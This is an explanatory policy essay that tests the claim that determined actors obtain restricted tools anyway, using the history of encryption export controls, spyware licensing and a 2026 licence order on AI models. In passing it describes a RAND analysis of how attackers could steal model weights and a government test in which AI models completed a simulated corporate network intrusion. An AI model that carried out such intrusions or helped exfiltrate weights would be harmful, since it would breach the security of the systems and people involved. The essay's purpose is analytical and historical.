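# Can determined actors get restricted tools whatever the rules? Evidence from past technology controls and what it implies for AI models

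## What does the claim that determined actors will get it anyway say, and what would test it?

Governments and companies restrict who may obtain certain tools, such as weapons and the machines that make them, some chemicals, some software and, lately, some AI models. An access control is any rule or technical measure that does this, such as a licence, a customer check, a regional block or a locked store. An export control is a law that requires a licence to transfer listed goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or foreign persons. Opponents of these controls often argue that determined actors will get the tool anyway, so the restriction burdens honest users without stopping the people it is meant to stop.

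Michael Aaron Cody makes a recent version of the claim in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an order it dropped after less than three weeks. Cody compares the order with the American attempt to treat strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and with a 2013 international agreement to control software for breaking into computers. Both ran into trouble, and Cody expects the same wherever the target is code, because anyone can send a file abroad in seconds. Cody makes an exception for hardware, arguing that limits on the machines that print the finest circuits on chips have slowed China because chips are physical objects that few firms make and nobody can smuggle in bulk.

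The economist Albert Hirschman called this type of objection the futility thesis, which holds that an attempted change is only superficial and leaves things as they were. He described it in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture at the University of Michigan. *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the book that grew out of the lecture, puts the thesis as the claim that reforms fail to "make a dent". Hirschman set it beside the perversity thesis, that a reform brings about the opposite of its aim, and the jeopardy thesis, that it endangers some earlier gain. He remarked that futility and perversity are hard to argue together, since a measure without effects cannot also have bad ones. Critics of technology controls often switch between the two. If a ban on selling chips to China pushes Chinese firms to build their own industry, the ban may well be a mistake, but it has had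 an effect.

Naming the type of argument does not refute it. Hirschman added in a footnote that any group out of power will use these theses, including progressives. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the book with showing that such objections are "often wrong", which means some may be right. Judging whether a given control is futile requires first stating exactly what the claim is, then checking it against the facts of the case.

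### Someone will, most will, or no difference

The weakest version of the claim, "someone will", is that at least one determined actor will succeed. A stronger version, "most will", is that the majority of those who try hard end up with the tool. *Tech denial*, an April 2026 opinion piece in the Deccan Herald, makes this version of the claim when it says that those under denial "usually find a way around it". The strongest version, "no difference", is that the same people get the same tool at about the same time and price as they would have without the control. Cody comes close to this in saying that the June order "did little to improve national security" because a rival company's model with similar abilities stayed on sale.

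"Someone will" can be true while "no difference" is badly false. Suppose that 100 groups want a tool, that all of them would have it if shops sold it freely, and that a control cuts each group's chance to 5 per cent. If the groups' fortunes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. Somebody getting through is then all but certain, and yet the control has kept out about 95 groups. (Real groups share suppliers and copy each other's tricks, so their fortunes are not independent. That makes the total more erratic but leaves the average alone.)

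The gap closes when one group's success gives everyone access. Smuggling out one machine gives a group only that machine, but a group that steals a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, can post them online for the other 99 to use with no determination of their own. Cody's remark about files is strongest here, but it applies less widely than Cody claims. Fable and Mythos are hosted models, which run on their owner's computers and that customers use over the internet. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States while their capabilities are available worldwide. The owner can end that access, as happened in June. By Cody's own account, the rival product undercut the order.

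A single success also matters more when the tool can kill on a large scale. If the 100 groups all want a nuclear weapon, five successes would be a catastrophe, and the control would be inadequate even though it was stopping many others. That would be a reason to tighten the control rather than drop it as useless.

### Who counts as determined

The claim that determined actors will get restricted tools anyway becomes true by definition if anyone who gives up is counted as never having been determined. No case could then disprove it, and it would have no bearing on whether controls work. To test the claim, one has to decide who is determined before knowing who succeeded. Here, a determined actor is someone who keeps trying after a first refusal and accepts expense and legal risk, but who may still fail.

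Security analysts already sort attackers in roughly this way, by capability. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, has five classes of "operational capacity", running from amateurs through professional hackers and crime syndicates to the most capable state agencies. The top class covers operations comparable to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND then interviewed specialists and scored how feasible each method of stealing a model would be for each class. It rated eight methods as likely infeasible for the three lower classes but likely feasible for one or both of the upper two. These scores are a rough average of opinion, not a count of break-ins, and the specialists disagreed most about the strongest attackers. They still show how the same defence can be good against one determined actor and poor against another.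 In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) accordingly ask what it would take to secure a particular asset against an adversary of a particular capability, leaving the asset and the capability to be specified.

For controls in general, it is useful to distinguish between states, firms, criminal groups, terrorist groups and lone individuals. States have intelligence services and laboratories, can wait for decades, and have little to fear from another country's courts. Firms have money and engineers, but they also have bank accounts and foreign customers to lose, so many obey rules they could easily break. Criminal groups treat a prohibition as a business expense and switch to another line of business when the current one stops being profitable. Terrorist groups may accept prison or death, but they work in hiding and find it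 hard to recruit or keep specialists. A lone individual mostly has time. The exception is an insider who already has access, and RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates.

Determined actors do not always have many resources. The Deccan Herald piece contrasts China, which has research institutions and a huge home market, with North Korea, which has "neither domestic capability nor willing partners", and concludes that the right strategy of denial depends on the kind of target. That seems generally right, but North Korea did build nuclear weapons, so a poor state that tries for long enough can evidently make up for much of what it lacks.

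### How an export licence works

An export licence is permission for a particular transfer. In the United States the main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under a 2018 statute. They cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. An exporter looks up the item on a published list. Whether it needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies, naming the buyer, any middlemen, the end user (whoever will finally use the item) and the declared use. Officials approve, refuse, or approve with conditions such as a ban on resale.

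The end-user check tests that declaration. The buyer signs a statement about who will use the item and for what, and the exporter and officials check whether the buyer is what it claims to be. Inspectors may visit before the sale, or afterwards to see whether the machine is at the stated location.

The obligations still apply after the item leaves the country. A licence requirement can cover re-export to another country, transfer to a new owner within the same country, and release to a foreign national in the exporting country. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June order covered all of these, including release to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The department imposed it through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and requires no published rule.

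Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the export control system grew up around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. Someone can refuse each transfer. A hosted model fits this system badly because it answers requests at any hour, and the closest equivalent to a sale is opening an account. In both cases, the procedure depends on knowing who the recipient or user really is.

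### The usual ways past

The simplest way to get around a licence requirement is to apply under another identity. A front company hides the real customer by posing as an ordinary importer with an ordinary use for the goods. Diversion is the movement of goods from a permitted buyer, which may be honest or a front, to a forbidden one, often through a third country. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes Chinese companies obtaining restricted goods through shell companies. Sometimes buyers can get around the rules without lying. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* pointed to a gap in American rules on AI services, under which a restricted Chinese parent company could lawfully get access through an unrestricted subsidiary in Singapore.

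Theft bypasses the seller. It works well for things that are small or can be copied without loss, but the thief doesn't get the training, spare parts and updates that come with a purchase.

Another state may also supply the tool, because it never joined the control or because it needs money or an ally. The Deccan Herald piece therefore argues that denying a tool requires both control of its supply and a coalition broad enough to block other sources. China, for example, restricted exports of gallium, a metal used in chips, while producing roughly 99 per cent of the world's primary supply. American buyers turned to Canada, Japan and Germany, and American consumption grew slightly, though prices rose.

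Developing a restricted technology independently is usually slower than getting it from others. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a historical review from the University of Maryland, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) conclude that independent development takes longer when facilities and expertise are harder and more expensive to acquire, even if materials are easy to get. Much of that expertise is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put in writing. The review also found that denying a technology to other countries spurs them to start developing it themselves.

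Substitution means using a different, uncontrolled tool that does much the same job. Cody made this point about the June order, which did not affect OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cody cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the same attack earlier, and more often. So GPT-5.5 was an available substitute but a weaker one, at least on that test.

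Controls work best against all these routes at a chokepoint, a step in making or delivering a tool that few suppliers can perform, so officials can police it. Gallagher and colleagues think such control is feasible for hardware that depends on scarce materials or components, but they expect attempts to deny access to a technology that is almost entirely software to fail. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is less pessimistic about AI, arguing that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

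### Four effects

A control can affect an actor who wants a tool in four ways. It can stop the actor from ever getting the tool (denial), make them get it later (delay), make it take more money, effort or risk to get (higher cost), or leave them with a worse version (quality loss). As an example of quality loss, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a competitive AI model on H800 chips, which are less sophisticated than the best chips American firms could buy.

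The effects overlap. A price that a state can easily pay will shut out most individuals, so the same rule can raise costs for the state and deny the tool to those individuals. A delay may last longer than a war, or longer than the group seeking the tool. Showing that an actor eventually got a tool therefore rules out denial, but not delay or higher cost.

Gallagher and colleagues write that denial-based efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction since the Cold War "slowed but rarely stopped" determined proliferators. Taken at face value, that supports the claim that most determined actors will succeed, and contradicts the claim that controls make no difference. The dispute over chips is partly about the same distinction. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI.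 This is a stronger claim than that China will get there eventually, because the controls were meant to slow China down. The Cipher Brief, also critical of the policy, says it has "undoubtedly bought time".

### The cases nobody sees

Most of the evidence on these questions has a selection effect, because the attempts we observe are not a fair sample of all attempts, or of all the people who considered one. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that 100 groups want a restricted tool. Sixty look at the rules and never try, 25 try and quietly give up, five end up in court, and ten succeed. Newspapers and court files then hold 15 cases, two-thirds of them successes, although only one in ten of the groups that wanted the tool got it.

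Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, argued that earlier studies of economic sanctions went wrong by looking only at sanctions that governments imposed. A target that expects to be hurt may give in when threatened, so the remaining cases are the stubborn ones. Nooruddin jointly estimated whether sanctions come about and whether they succeed, and found the two processes connected. The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. The introduction to an ISSF roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book about American nonproliferation policy notes that it is hard to observe whether sanctions work, because leaders anticipate them when deciding whether to pursue a bomb.

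The public record can also be biased the other way. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy agency that steals a design has good reason to keep the theft secret, so for the strongest actors the record may miss successes more often than failures. The direction of the bias depends on who is trying to get the technology and who keeps the records.

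Each reading needs a different test. One documented success establishes "someone will", so supporters of the claim never lack examples. Testing "most will" requires a count of serious attempts, including those that failed. Testing "no difference" requires a comparison with a world that lacks the control. Nobody can observe that world, so researchers use substitutes, such as prices before and after a rule, or the dates when restricted and unrestricted countries reached the same technology. The strongest evidence against the claim would be actors of known effort and means who tried, then stopped or settled for something worse. Such actors seldom publicize this, and what is known of them tends to come from trials, defectors and the archives of fallen governments.

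## Why did export controls fail to keep strong encryption from those who wanted it?

Cody cites encryption as one precedent for the failure of AI controls, and it is one of the best examples for the argument that such controls are futile. In the 1990s, anyone who took some trouble could get strong encryption, inside or outside the United States. It is harder to tell how much the controls affected everyone else.

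Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer the key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and its length decides how many keys an eavesdropper has to try. Each extra bit doubles the number. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, reckon that in 1992 a personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in a month or so by the crudest methods. The same machine would have needed more than 5,000 years for 56 bits, although an intelligence agency would have had many much faster ones. At 128 bits, trying every key is out of the question for anybody. (Diffie co-invented one of the techniques in dispute, and both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with exports to lose, so they were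 hardly neutral.)

After the Second World War, the United States ran two systems of export control. The State Department licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Nearly all customers for cryptography were then military, so the State Department treated every kind as a munition, on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It kept this classification long after computers had begun to exchange money and records. Each export needed its own licence, which could take weeks or months. Applications had to name the customer, which software firms that sold through resellers often could not do. For dual-use goods, officials had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get the product elsewhere. The munitions law had no such requirement, so officials could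 refuse a sale without considering whether the refusal would keep encryption from the buyer.

### From journals to a printed book

Until the 1970s the government had hardly any private cryptographers to worry about. Then IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method with a 56-bit key that the government adopted in 1977 for its sensitive but unclassified data. Around the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never shared a secret communicate securely over an open line.

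The NSA tried to stop cryptography research before it could spread. According to Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, people at the agency pressed the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research, and failed. The agency then told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a symposium on cryptography would break the arms export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began talks with universities through a committee of the American Council on Education. It hoped the committee would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the members proposed only that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA for comment. Diffie and Landau call the effort "a dramatic failure". Vermeer is less critical, saying the talks led to an agreement that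 the government had some legitimate interest in reviewing the work, and credits that agreement for the early success of the controls. The papers were still published, and anyone with access to a university library could learn how strong encryption worked.

The controls could still restrict products. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed that exports using either of two RSA algorithms would get quick approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

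The agreement relied on companies seeking permission to export. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in encryption, had already written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program that combined well-known techniques with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In 1991 copies reached the internet and spread abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before the government dropped the case without explanation in 1996. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the program's human-readable text, as a book in a typeface that was easy to scan. Officials did not block the book, and they came to hold that the rules covered source code in electronic form but not on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program.

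Most researchers with cryptographic code to publish ignored the law, according to Diffie and Landau. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued instead, arguing that the First Amendment gave him the right to publish the code of a new algorithm electronically without a licence. A federal district court agreed in 1996, as did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules and the court declared the matter moot. The courts therefore never settled whether the government may license source code. While the case was pending, the government's legal position was too doubtful for it to enforce the rules with much confidence.

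### The retreat

In 1993 the government had also tried to compete by proposing Clipper, an 80-bit encryption system that was stronger than DES but left copies of the keys with federal agencies so that investigators could decrypt messages. Few people adopted it.

The National Research Council's 1996 report hurt the policy more, partly because of who wrote it. Congress had asked for the study, 13 of the 16 panel members received security clearances, and the chair, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior official in Ronald Reagan's State Department. Many opponents of the controls expected the panel to back the administration. Instead, it found that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm and was inevitable in the long run. It recommended letting firms export DES easily, while keeping some controls and relaxing them gradually.

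The administration relaxed its controls slowly. During 1997 and 1998 it let firms export DES if they promised to develop systems from which the authorities could recover keys. In September 1998 it eased exports of keys up to 56 bits, but by then customers wanted 128. Later that year it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinate export controls, to limit its exemption for mass-market products to those with keys of up to 64 bits. Then news of ECHELON, an American and British eavesdropping network, convinced many Europeans that they needed protection from American interception, and European governments began to set their own policies.

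In 1999 a bill to loosen the rules cleared five committees of the House of Representatives. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes, and from 14 January 2000 key length largely stopped determining whether a product could be exported. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the controls that remained included a review of products before sale, reporting afterwards, and licensing of strong encryption for foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". Diffie and Landau point out that products for protecting large communications networks, the main target of American interception, did not qualify for the lighter rules. The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from individuals and small firms, which it could not do, and kept its controls where the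 customers were few and easy to identify.

Diffie and Landau attribute the collapse of the controls to several pressures. The internet created demand for encryption and made information harder to hold back. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, often came from loose groups of programmers in several countries, so officials had no accountable manufacturer to license. If such a program left the United States without encryption, foreigners could add it. The armed forces also had an interest in looser controls, because they wanted to buy cheaper off-the-shelf software and manufacturers had little reason to put good security into products they could not export.

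### Counting the alternatives

While Congress debated export controls, strong encryption was already available from outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, listed 805 hardware and software products from 35 other countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms with longer keys than DES. The researchers found the 149 additions in three weeks by asking for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, checking trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. They had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged their average quality comparable with that of American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser rules, paid for part of the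 work, and two of the five authors worked for an American security software firm, but they published the list, so sceptics could check it.

Some foreign firms benefited from the American rules. Exported American browsers had only 40-bit encryption, and Brokat, a German company, sold banks a program that raised this to 128 bits. A committee advising the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that Brokat held half of the European internet banking market. Cybernetica, an Estonian firm, advertised long keys and no backdoors (hidden ways for a government to get in).

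In a follow-up, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar looked for products people could switch to if the United States or Britain forced companies to build in backdoors. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter suggested about 600, and the rest came from Wikipedia lists, app stores and web searches. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent open source. Open-source products are especially hard to suppress. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, others continued versions of it in France, Germany and Tanzania.

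Both totals are minimums, and the 2016 team could have found dozens more products by searching longer. The drop from 805 foreign products to 546 therefore doesn't mean much, especially as very few of the 1999 products were still around. The 1999 survey shows that the rules had not denied strong encryption to the rest of the world, since a buyer had at least 167 alternatives. But a list of products can't support Schneier and colleagues' stronger reading, that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the worldwide availability of encryption. Neither team counted users, so we can't tell from the surveys how many more people would have had strong encryption without the rules.

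### Whom the rules bound

Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, perhaps the ones national security officials worried about most, could still get it. This judgement relies on the 1996 National Research Council report, not on measurement, but it fits what is known about how people come to use encryption.

Hardly anyone buys security for its own sake, and most people use whatever comes with their browser or email program. In the 1990s the maker was usually American, and a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing two versions that had to work together was expensive, and selling a stronger one at home would have shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many firms therefore built to the export standard for everyone, so the controls also weakened security inside the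 United States. Diffie and Landau think that by then the government valued this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one. In a 1996 study summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, even the Commerce Department and the NSA accepted that the controls might have discouraged American firms from improving the security of general-purpose software.

The government could therefore control the encryption that came as standard, but someone who wanted stronger encryption could install PGP and persuade a few correspondents to do the same. A bank could hardly ask all its customers to do that.

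Whether the policy worked depends on its purpose. Interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. When few people encrypt, encryption itself marks a message as interesting, but when many do, even with 40-bit keys, the recordings fill the eavesdropper's disks. An agency monitoring the world's communications therefore benefits greatly when most people don't encrypt, even if a few use PGP. By that measure, Diffie and Landau, both critics of the controls, say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

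In public, officials in the 1990s talked mostly about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, who had the most reason to find stronger encryption. Schneier and colleagues likewise argue that requiring backdoors in American products would catch criminals who are too careless or lazy to switch, and leave everyone else with the weakness. They add that police would catch the careless ones anyway through their other mistakes, but they offer no data for this. The claim may be hasty, because most criminals are not very careful and police may need every mistake they can get.

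### Export-grade

To sell abroad, firms built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into their software, and standards bodies included them in the common rules for securing web traffic. When a browser connects to a secure site, it lists the methods it accepts and the site picks one. In the 1990s, these lists included methods that used public keys of 512 bits or fewer. Public keys that short are weak because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem instead of trying every value, so public keys have to be much longer than the keys described earlier. The legal reason for these methods disappeared in 2000, but many websites kept supporting them so that old software could still connect.

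In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. Up-to-date browsers no longer asked for export-grade keys, but many had a bug that made them accept one. An attacker on the network between browser and site could ask the site for its export-grade key, pass it to the browser, work out the secret half and then impersonate the site. Many servers reused the same key for days, which gave the attacker time to do this. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, put the cost of working out the secret half at about $100. On 3 March, 36.7 per cent of the web servers whose certificates browsers trusted still supported these keys, and a week later 6.5 per cent did. The NSA's website had been among those still allowing the old encryption, according to Dark Reading's *FREAK Out*.

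A second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it needed no browser bug. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019, updating a 2015 paper) explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that most of the affected servers relied on the same two 512-bit primes. After a week of computing on each prime, the team could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4 per cent of those with secure sites were vulnerable. These figures count exposed sites, not victims. Both attacks were researchers' demonstrations, and a real attacker would also have had to get onto the network between the user and the site.

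Anyone could read about those weaknesses in the published standards, but other designers hid theirs. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that a mobile data cipher with a 64-bit key gave only about 40 bits of security. The cause was a pattern so unlikely to arise by chance that they concluded it was deliberate.

TETRA, a European radio standard used by police forces, prisons, emergency services, and operators of pipelines and electricity networks, has a similar history. *All cops are broadcasting*, by Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, describes these uses and shows that one of the standard's four encryption algorithms, advertised as having an 80-bit key, secretly cut the key to 32 bits. An ordinary laptop could crack it in less than a minute, according to Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created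 TETRA "Backdoor"*. ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, has said that the designers shortened the key to comply with export regulations. A later analysis, *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, objects that an openly 32-bit key would have complied too, so the regulations explain the weakness better than the secrecy. Police forces and utilities that European governments had no wish to spy on ended up with the weak version.

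### Crypto AG

A customer can't tell whether an encryption device is any good by looking at it. The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA noted that foreign buyers sometimes chose products labeled as stronger because they could not check the real strength. Many governments had the same problem with Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The reports drew on the two agencies' internal histories. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military governments were among the customers. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

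Until the story came out, anyone counting cases would have said these governments had succeeded in getting encryption, since they had bought it from a seemingly neutral supplier. But the encryption was weaker than they knew. That can be worse than having none, because a government that knows it has no secure line is careful about what it says. The Soviet Union and China, whose messages Washington most wanted to read, never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western ties and had cryptographers of their own.

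PGP's users were better placed than most of Crypto AG's customers because outsiders could search PGP's public source code for hidden weaknesses. But even sound encryption hides only the content of a message. Diffie and Landau observe that records of who contacted whom seem to have been more useful against terrorists than wiretaps. Mobile phones that al-Qaeda members believed were anonymous led investigators to several of them and helped break up some cells.

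## Have licences and vetting kept hacking tools and spyware from abusers?

Cody's other precedent for the failure of AI controls is the 2013 agreement on software for breaking into computers. This software crosses borders as easily as encryption does, but it goes out of date faster because phone and computer makers keep fixing the flaws it depends on. Someone has to keep finding new ways in, and a seller that does this for its customers can also stop.

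Commercial spyware gives its operator secret remote access to someone's phone or computer, including the messages, camera and microphone. Many of its makers say they sell only to governments. It gets in through exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in other software. *Mythical Beasts*, an Atlantic Council study of middlemen (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), cites specialists who said that a product usually needs a chain of exploits. When Apple or Google repairs one of the flaws, the chain breaks and the vendor has to find or buy a replacement. A government that buys spyware is therefore paying for a steady supply of exploits, and often for servers, training and technical support too.

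Attack-simulation software depends much less on its maker. Companies hire security testers to break into their networks, and the testers use this software to imitate criminals. Much of what it does happens after the intruder has got in, so it needs few secret software flaws, and an old copy can stay useful for years. Criminals want the same functions and have copied the best-known program, Cobalt Strike, on a large scale.

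### The 2013 entries

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who had earlier agreed the 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption, keep a common list of goods to license. In December 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software", meaning roughly software that evades a device's monitoring or defences in order to take data or run an outsider's instructions. *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, by lawyers at Wiggin and Dana, explains that the entries cover systems, software and technology specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. For spyware, they cover the police agency's console and servers but not the program it plants on a victim's phone. If the members had listed that program too, every victim who carried an infected phone across a border would have been exporting a controlled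 item.

The Wassenaar control list has no legal force in the United States until the government writes it into American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), on 20 May 2015 and took comments until 20 July. Security researchers objected strongly. They often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, then explain it to whoever can repair the flaw, who may well be abroad, and they feared that the explanation would count as controlled technology. In a letter dated 20 July, Sergey Bratus, a researcher at Dartmouth College, said that the wording was overbroad and vague and that the bureau's published clarification had fixed neither problem. Cisco warned of "significant unintended consequences", and Google, Symantec and FireEye also criticised the draft, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep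 U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

Privacy International, which campaigns against spyware, read the draft rules differently. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), it argued that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. That may have been correct, but a researcher who faces penalties for exporting without a licence has to plan for the possibility that an official might read the rules differently.

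The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule in late July. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, and the American version took effect only in 2022. These objections were about harm to people who defend computers, which is closer to Hirschman's jeopardy thesis than to his futility thesis. The withdrawal is little evidence of whether abusers could have got round the rule.

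### Abusers with permission

The entries have applied in the European Union since the end of 2014, so Europe offers a better test. Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold a spyware program to Ecuador, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia among others, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a 2024 survey of the spyware trade. As early as 2012, another Italian firm, RCS Lab, helped sell it to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Much of this is public only because hackers published Hacking Team's internal files in 2015. The Italian authorities had given the company a global licence, which let it sell to many countries without applying each time. They revoked the licence in 2016, but the company kept operating. A Swiss-based investor bought it in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs, and a year later the news site Vice reported that it was struggling.

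FinFisher, a spyware maker with British and German roots, had a similar list of customers. In 2011, protesters who entered the offices of Egypt's state security service found an offer for FinFisher's software. In 2012, researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found the spyware in emails sent to Bahraini activists. The German authorities eventually enforced the new rules. In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling to Turkey's secret service without an export licence, but the company had already gone bankrupt.

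Governments have sometimes helped spyware reach abusers. A European Parliament committee concluded that the Greek government had facilitated the export of Predator, spyware from the Intellexa group of companies. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of war crimes, then abused it. Vetting by country also misses abuse by respectable buyers. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), an update of the 2024 survey, reports that the Italian government used spyware from the Israeli firm Paragon Solutions on human rights defenders. Paragon had presented itself as an ethical vendor, and Italy, an EU democracy, would have passed almost any check.

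Most of these cases don't fit well with the claim that determined actors will get restricted tools anyway. As far as anyone knows, Saudi Arabia did not have to get around the Italian licensing office, because the office had already approved a wide range of sales. The officials who grant licences also work for governments that buy spyware themselves. At least 80 countries have bought commercial spyware, and 14 of the EU's 27 members have bought it from one vendor, Israel's NSO Group. A licensing system can hardly keep spyware from abusers if the officials running it rarely want to refuse a sale.

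### Resellers

A middleman can help buyers and sellers get around a rule that does stand in their way. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, set up a company in Cyprus in 2017 to promote its spyware outside Israel, which Roberts and colleagues describe as a way to bypass the EU's export rules. Bangladesh forbids its own agencies to trade directly with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 an Intellexa company sold equipment to a Swiss firm operating out of the British Virgin Islands, and Bangladesh got the equipment from that firm.

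In Mexico, official documents have exposed a network of ten firms that resold NSO's Pegasus spyware to government buyers. Their contracts seem to have hidden both the product and its maker's name. The firms had been in business since at least 2011, but the 2024 survey included none of them. Graham and colleagues suspect that many more resellers remain hidden.

Specialists whom Roberts and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 blamed brokers and resellers for pushing up prices, so buyers who need these intermediaries to get around the controls probably pay more. The trade is too secretive for anyone to say how much more, but a state with an intelligence budget can presumably afford it.

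### Blacklists and sanctions

The United States turned from licensing exports to punishing sellers. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on its Entity List, which bars anyone from sending them listed American goods or software without a licence. It added four Intellexa companies in 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury went further and imposed financial sanctions on five Intellexa companies, on their founder Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence commander, and on his associate Sara Hamou. The State Department also began refusing visas to people in the spyware trade.

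The two surveys are the best attempt to measure what happened next. The first covers 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries from 1992 to 2023, including 49 vendors. The second covers 561 in 46 countries through 2024. Both describe vendors that rename themselves, set up branches in friendlier countries and keep trading. Graham and colleagues found these practices largely unchanged in 2024. They also counted 31 American investors in the industry that Washington was trying to shrink, up from 11.

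These counts are less damning than they sound. Only seven of the 49 vendors in the first survey (14.3 per cent) had changed their names. Candiru did so four times, but the Atlantic Council dates those changes to between 2016 and 2020, before the blacklisting, so they can't have been a response. The second survey is also biased towards survival, because the researchers recorded a firm as active if they found no sign of activity in 2024 but no sign that it had closed either. Like the lists of encryption products, a list of companies leaves out the number of users, so it can't show whether governments infected more or fewer phones after 2021.

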